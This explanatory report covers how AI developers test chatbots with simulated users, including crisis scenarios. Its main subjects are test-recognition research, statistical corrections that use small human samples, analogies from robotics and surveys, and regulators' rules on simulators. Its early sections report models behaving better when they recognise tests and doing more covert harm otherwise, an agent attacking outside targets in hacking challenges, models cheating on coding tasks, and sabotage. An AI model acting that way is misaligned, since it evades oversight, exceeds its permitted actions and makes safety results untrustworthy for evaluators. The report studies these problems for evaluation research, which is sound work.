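GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but mentioned being tested much less often while taking one. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made most of the tests recognisable. None of these tests used simulated patients, so the figures don't show how often a model would recognise a crisis test like VERA-MH.

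A model can recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, so counting such statements can miss some cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, describes a method that looks for recognition in the model's internal activity. The method found clear signs of unstated recognition in 6.5 percent of the model's turns, while the model mentioned it in only about 1.1 percent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test recognition in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell it is being tested.

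Test recognition seems to be increasing in some model families. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 50.6 percent of samples from Astra at its highest reasoning setting included statements recognising the test. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of this recognition and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

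*Beam Model Technical Report* found that in most safety tests, the model Beam was about as likely to mention being tested as it was in real use. The exception was a test with jailbreaks, where Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting one. Beam's developers think saying so may help it resist attacks.

### Making tests harder to recognise

In Anthropic's tool Petri, a language model called the auditor tests another model by playing the user and simulating any tools. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the developers tried to make these tests more realistic by rewriting the scenarios with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in how often Claude models recognized that they were being tested.

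Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but they weren't necessarily safer. Some models didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave because it was surrounded by ordinary details in the more realistic scenarios.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. A judge model compared each test transcript with transcripts from real use and picked the one it thought was real. It chose the test transcript 4.6 percent of the time before the change and 32.8 percent afterwards, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks about as often as before. The researchers caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost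 certain it isn't being tested, and these tests were still far from making a model that certain.

They had less success with chats, where showing the auditor messages from real people in vulnerable situations did little to make its own messages more convincing in tests for sycophancy. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, both models mentioned in about 1 percent of replies that they might be in a test. Real situations can therefore look like tests, so even a perfectly realistic simulated crisis might too.

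### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a chatbot fails with probability $f_{\text{yes}}$ when it takes a conversation for a test and $f_{\text{no}}$ when it doesn't. If it takes a share $q_{\text{sim}}$ of simulated conversations and $q_{\text{real}}$ of real ones for tests, and nothing else differs, the signed gap is

$$\Delta=(q_{\text{sim}}-q_{\text{real}})(f_{\text{no}}-f_{\text{yes}})$$

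Suppose a chatbot recognises half of all tests and never mistakes real use for a test. It never fails when it recognises a test, and it fails 4 percent of the time otherwise. Its failure rate is then 2 percent in tests and 4 percent in real use. If recognising a test didn't affect its behaviour, the two rates would be the same, however many tests it recognised.

There is evidence that models sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of recognised and unrecognised tests, because the tests that a model recognises may be the most extreme ones.

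A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and found that it sometimes attacked outside targets. When the rules didn't mention internet access, it did so in 60 of 499 runs. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the test exaggerates the danger. But this is not much reassurance, because the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their limits.

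Making a test more realistic can also lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an experiment with agents based on Google's Gemini in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to near zero. Because both changed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from realism.

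### Why the same ability helps robots

Domain randomisation works better when a robot policy can use memory to recognise its environment. A walking robot that detects its feet slipping can shorten its steps. Recognising the real floor helps because the robot's task is the same as in simulation, to walk without falling.

A chatbot can use the same ability to behave well only in tests. Suppose it trains only with simulated users who all write in a recognisable style. It could learn to be safe with everyone, or only with users who write in that style. Both behaviours would earn the same score, so training wouldn't favour the one that also protects real users. Adding more personas won't help if they still write in that style. Replayed conversations remove that clue, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests no more often than it did real conversations. However, they can be used to train or test only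 one reply at a time.

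## Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

A developer can get an accurate failure rate from unrealistic simulated users by running a small number of the same tests with people and adjusting the simulated failure rate by the difference in results. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general version for predictions made by machine-learning models, and roboticists have since applied it to simulators.

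### How the correction works

The developer runs a large number $N$ of scenarios with simulated users only. They then run a much smaller number $n$ of other scenarios twice, once with a simulated user and once with a person. Write $f$ for the simulated result and $Y$ for the human one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe conversation. The corrected failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i-f(x_i)\right]$$

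where $\tilde x_j$ are the scenarios run only in simulation and $x_i$ the paired ones. The first term is the ordinary simulated failure rate. The second is an estimate of the signed gap. If the simulator misses failures, the second term adds them back, so the corrected rate is right on average however bad the simulator is.

Its variance also has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat F)=\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

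The first part is tiny when there are thousands of simulated conversations. The second depends on how often the person and the simulated user get different results in the same scenario.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 2 percent of 10,000 simulated conversations, and the developer also runs 200 paired scenarios with these results:

| | Simulated user: failure | Simulated user: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Person: failure | 3 | 7 |
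| Person: safe | 1 | 189 |

The chatbot failed in 10 of the 200 human trials and 4 of the 200 matching simulated ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. Adding this difference to the failure rate in the 10,000 simulated conversations gives a corrected rate of 5 percent. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the human trials alone, so the simulated conversations add about as much information as 40 more human trials would have.

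The corrected rate here equals the human rate in the paired set because the simulated rate is 2 percent in both sets of scenarios. If the chatbot had instead failed with 6 of the 200 simulated users in the paired set, those scenarios would look harder than usual, and the corrected rate would be 4 percent.

### Failing in the same scenarios

Simulation adds precision only if the chatbot tends to fail with simulated users in the same scenarios where it fails with people. In the table, there are always 10 failures with people and 4 with simulated users, and only the number of scenarios where both occur varies. The standard error from the human trials alone is 1.54 points.

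| Failures in common | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With two or fewer failures in common, the plain correction is less precise than ignoring the simulator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by multiplying the simulated results by a weight $\lambda$:

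$$\hat F_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{sim}}-\bar f_{\text{paired}}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the failure rate with people, $\bar f_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulated failure rate in the same paired scenarios, and $\bar f_{\text{sim}}$ is the rate in the scenarios run only in simulation. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human trials. The developer estimates the best weight from the data. In the example with three failures in common, the best weight is about 0.7. With a large enough sample, the tuned estimate is essentially never worse than an estimate from the human trials alone.

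Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, express the variance with the best weight in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and real results, measured scenario by scenario:

$$\text{Var}(\hat F_\lambda)=\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

The correlations used earlier to validate robot simulators compared average scores across policies. This correlation is measured across many scenarios for a single policy or chatbot, and a simulator can do well on one type of correlation and badly on the other.

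Even unlimited simulation reduces the variance only by the fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. If each result is a simple pass or fail, and the chatbot fails a tenth as often with simulated users as with people, $\rho^2$ can't exceed about 0.1, so the developer could save at most about 10 percent of the human trials. Results from a simulator that greatly overstates safety can therefore be corrected, but the correction requires almost as many human trials as testing without the simulator.

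### What the correction assumes

The paired scenarios and the simulated-only ones must come from the same population, the one the developer wants to know about. If 90 percent of the scenarios involve a crisis, the corrected rate applies to a service where 90 percent of users are in crisis. A developer can include more high-risk scenarios, but must know how much more likely each was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly. If the developer picks the paired scenarios because they look interesting, the correction is not valid.

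The developer also mustn't use the same paired results both to adjust the simulated users and to calculate the correction. The simulated users would match these 200 people better than they match anyone else, so the estimated gap would be too small. One solution is to split the human data into several parts, adjust the simulator using all but one, measure its error on the part left out, and repeat for each part.

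The same judge should grade the simulated and the real conversations. Otherwise the measured difference mixes the simulated user's errors with disagreements between judges. A shared judge can still be wrong about both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to a judge's errors, using a sample of conversations that people have also graded. Suppose 6 percent of conversations are true failures, and the judge misses a fifth of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. If clinicians regrade 200 randomly chosen conversations, this second correction has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, nearly as large as the uncertainty from the human trials.

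The correction also can't remove bias in the human trials. If the participants in the paired set are role-playing, the method estimates how often the chatbot fails with role-players, which may differ from how often it fails with people who really have the problem. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference.

### Savings in robot tests

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests the method, which it calls SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The researchers used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each analysis used 60 paired results and hundreds of extra simulated ones.

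For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 percent. The tests of the second policy used four starting positions, one much harder than the others. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulated scores distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions.

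The extra simulated objects came from a separate library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The method requires the real and simulated objects to be samples from one population, and these weren't. Badithela and colleagues removed the kinds of library objects that had no real counterpart, which helps, but the guarantee is still weaker than if both sets had come from the same collection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same method for delicate robot tasks, describes a cleaner design that samples all the scenarios together and then randomly chooses which ones to run on the real robot.

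Savings can be much larger when simulated results correlate closely with real ones. *Sim2Val* reconstructed recordings of real drives through intersections in a simulator and ran them again. The correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. Using 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 percent, which would otherwise have taken 807 real drives. In a test of how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by about 0.3 percent.

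Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only about 6 percent, because the real trials used to train the model could not also be used for the estimate.

A conversation is probably more like the walking robot than the recorded drive. In the drives, the recorded road and cars largely determine how close the nearest vehicle comes, but a persona and scenario leave much more of a conversation open. In the Oxford medical trial, for example, the simulated patients did not help predict which scenarios would make it hard for people to name a relevant condition. The correction could have removed the overstatement of about 26 points, but it would probably have reduced the number of participants needed only slightly, if at all.

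### Simulated people in surveys and experiments

Social scientists have tried the method with language models that stand in for survey participants. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to one question about diet and two about economics and politics. Without correction, their four ways of simulating people had average errors of 35 to 86 percent of the true value. With the tuned correction and 100 human answers, the errors fell to between 3 and 5 percent.

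The gain in precision was small. Averaged over the three questions, the tuned correction gave 100 human answers the precision of 101 to 107, and the best single result was 114. The plain correction gave them the precision of only 57 to 68, because the simulated answers predicted each person's answers so poorly. Krsteski and colleagues also found that it was better to use most of the human answers for the correction than for fine-tuning the simulator.

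In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report a similar gain from a much larger experiment on moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave results at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given. Better models might improve on this, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people are hard to predict in principle, since the same person often answers the same question differently on another day.

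They also explain why even accurate models need the correction. In a simulation they cite, a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but an estimate that treated those labels as human data was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than another. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats the problem as measurement error in economics, concludes that simulated subjects can amplify human ones but not fully replace them.

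A developer can't avoid human trials by checking whether several simulators agree, because agreement can't reveal an error they all share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and found that all six shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that agreement across simulated customers can't replace a human check.

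Disagreement was more useful because it identified unreliable estimates of the difference between two countries fairly well, so a developer could use it to decide where to run human trials first. But estimates with less disagreement still weren't safe to accept. After Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8 percent of the remaining comparisons that could be settled were wrong by more than 10 percentage points, down from 63.7 percent.

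Zerhoudi also measured the shared error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. A correction can therefore partly carry over to a new group, though about two-thirds of the error remained here.

### Corrections and new versions

Chatbot developers would like to reuse a correction when they release a new version, but the gap between simulated and human conversations may have changed. Suppose the old chatbot fails in 2 percent of simulated conversations and 5 percent of human ones, and the new version also fails in 2 percent of simulated conversations. Adding the old correction of 3 points gives an estimated failure rate of 5 percent with people. But if the new version is warmer and people come to depend on it in ways simulated users don't, the real rate might be 8 percent.

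Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studied a similar problem at Spotify. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. On an archive of tests from the website Upworthy, simulated readers showed only 39 percent of the effect measured in people. A correction learned from the human data closed the gap. To use that correction without new human data, a company must assume that the relationship between simulated and human responses stays the same and that the simulated response captures everything about the change that matters to people. Persson and colleagues say these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful, and that a new kind of change still needs a test with people.

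Old trials can make new ones more informative. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, trained a model on 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions of a self-driving policy to predict which situations would be difficult. They then corrected its predictions with 200 tests of the current version. The variance of the resulting estimate was 38.4 percent lower than with the 200 tests alone, about the same as running 325 tests. The experiment used a detailed simulator in place of the real world, so the saving on real roads could be different.

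The same approach could suit a chatbot that is updated often. Human conversations with earlier versions would help predict which scenarios are difficult, and a small set of new ones would measure the current version's errors. For harmless scenarios, 200 participants would cost £450 in fees at the £2.25 each that the Oxford trial paid.

### What regulators ask of simulators

Regulators of cars and medical devices accept simulated evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, allows simulation particularly for situations that are difficult to create on a test track or road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for that situation, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

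The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires an assessment of what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software and data are sound, whether the people using it are competent, and whether it suits the vehicle's intended conditions of use. Approval still includes physical tests, and manufacturers must report on safety after the vehicles are in service.

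The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computational models for medical devices recommends stronger evidence for a model when using it to support a decision carries more risk. That risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The guidance also distinguishes between fitting a model to data and validating it against independent data. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not machine-learning models, so it doesn't directly apply to a simulated patient played by a language model.

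Rules for AI cover simulators in less detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, lists simulations among the possible methods and calls for results that fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. It doesn't require paired trials with people or set a limit on the signed gap. It concentrates on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a test with simulated users in crisis may fall outside it.

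California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for responding to users with suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports describe real use, and the law doesn't say how an operator should validate a simulated test.

### Which requirements could carry over

Several requirements for cars and devices would work for chatbots with little change. A developer could state which decision a simulated test supports, which users and languages it covers, and which versions of the chatbot, simulated user and judge it used. The developer could also keep some human conversations separate for validation, and require more of them to decide whether to release a crisis chatbot than to help find faults.

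Simulated users are harder to validate part by part than simulated cars. An engineer can check a simulated tyre, camera and brake one at a time, and each check remains useful when the driving software changes. A simulated person has no such parts, and people's behaviour depends on the chatbot. A regulator would therefore have to decide how large an update can be before the developer needs new human trials. Requiring trials for every small change would be slow, but a single validation could be out of date within weeks.

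Rare failures are a problem for the statistics too. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in a thousand, 200 human trials will contain no failures about 82 percent of the time. If the simulated trials contain none either, the formula gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero, although a rate as high as 1.5 percent is consistent with the human results. To estimate a rate of one in a thousand with a standard error of one-fifth of that rate, a developer would need about 25,000 human conversations. A simulator with a correlation of 0.63 would reduce that to about 15,000. The correction also applies to the average, which Luo and colleagues note in *Sim2Val* may not capture the rare, severe cases that matter for safety.

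Some failures are too dangerous to stage. Car makers can drive at a soft dummy instead of a pedestrian, and the dummy only has to look and move like a person for a few seconds. The nearest equivalent for a crisis chatbot is a role-playing participant, who has to respond like someone in despair for the whole conversation.

Recorded drives suggest a way around this for chatbots already in use. A company could take a random sample of real crisis conversations, with the users' permission, give simulated users the same situations, and compare how often the chatbot fails in the real and simulated conversations. Nobody would have to stage a crisis. But the company would have to write each simulated user's instructions from the transcript, which would not include any suicidal thoughts the person hid from the chatbot.
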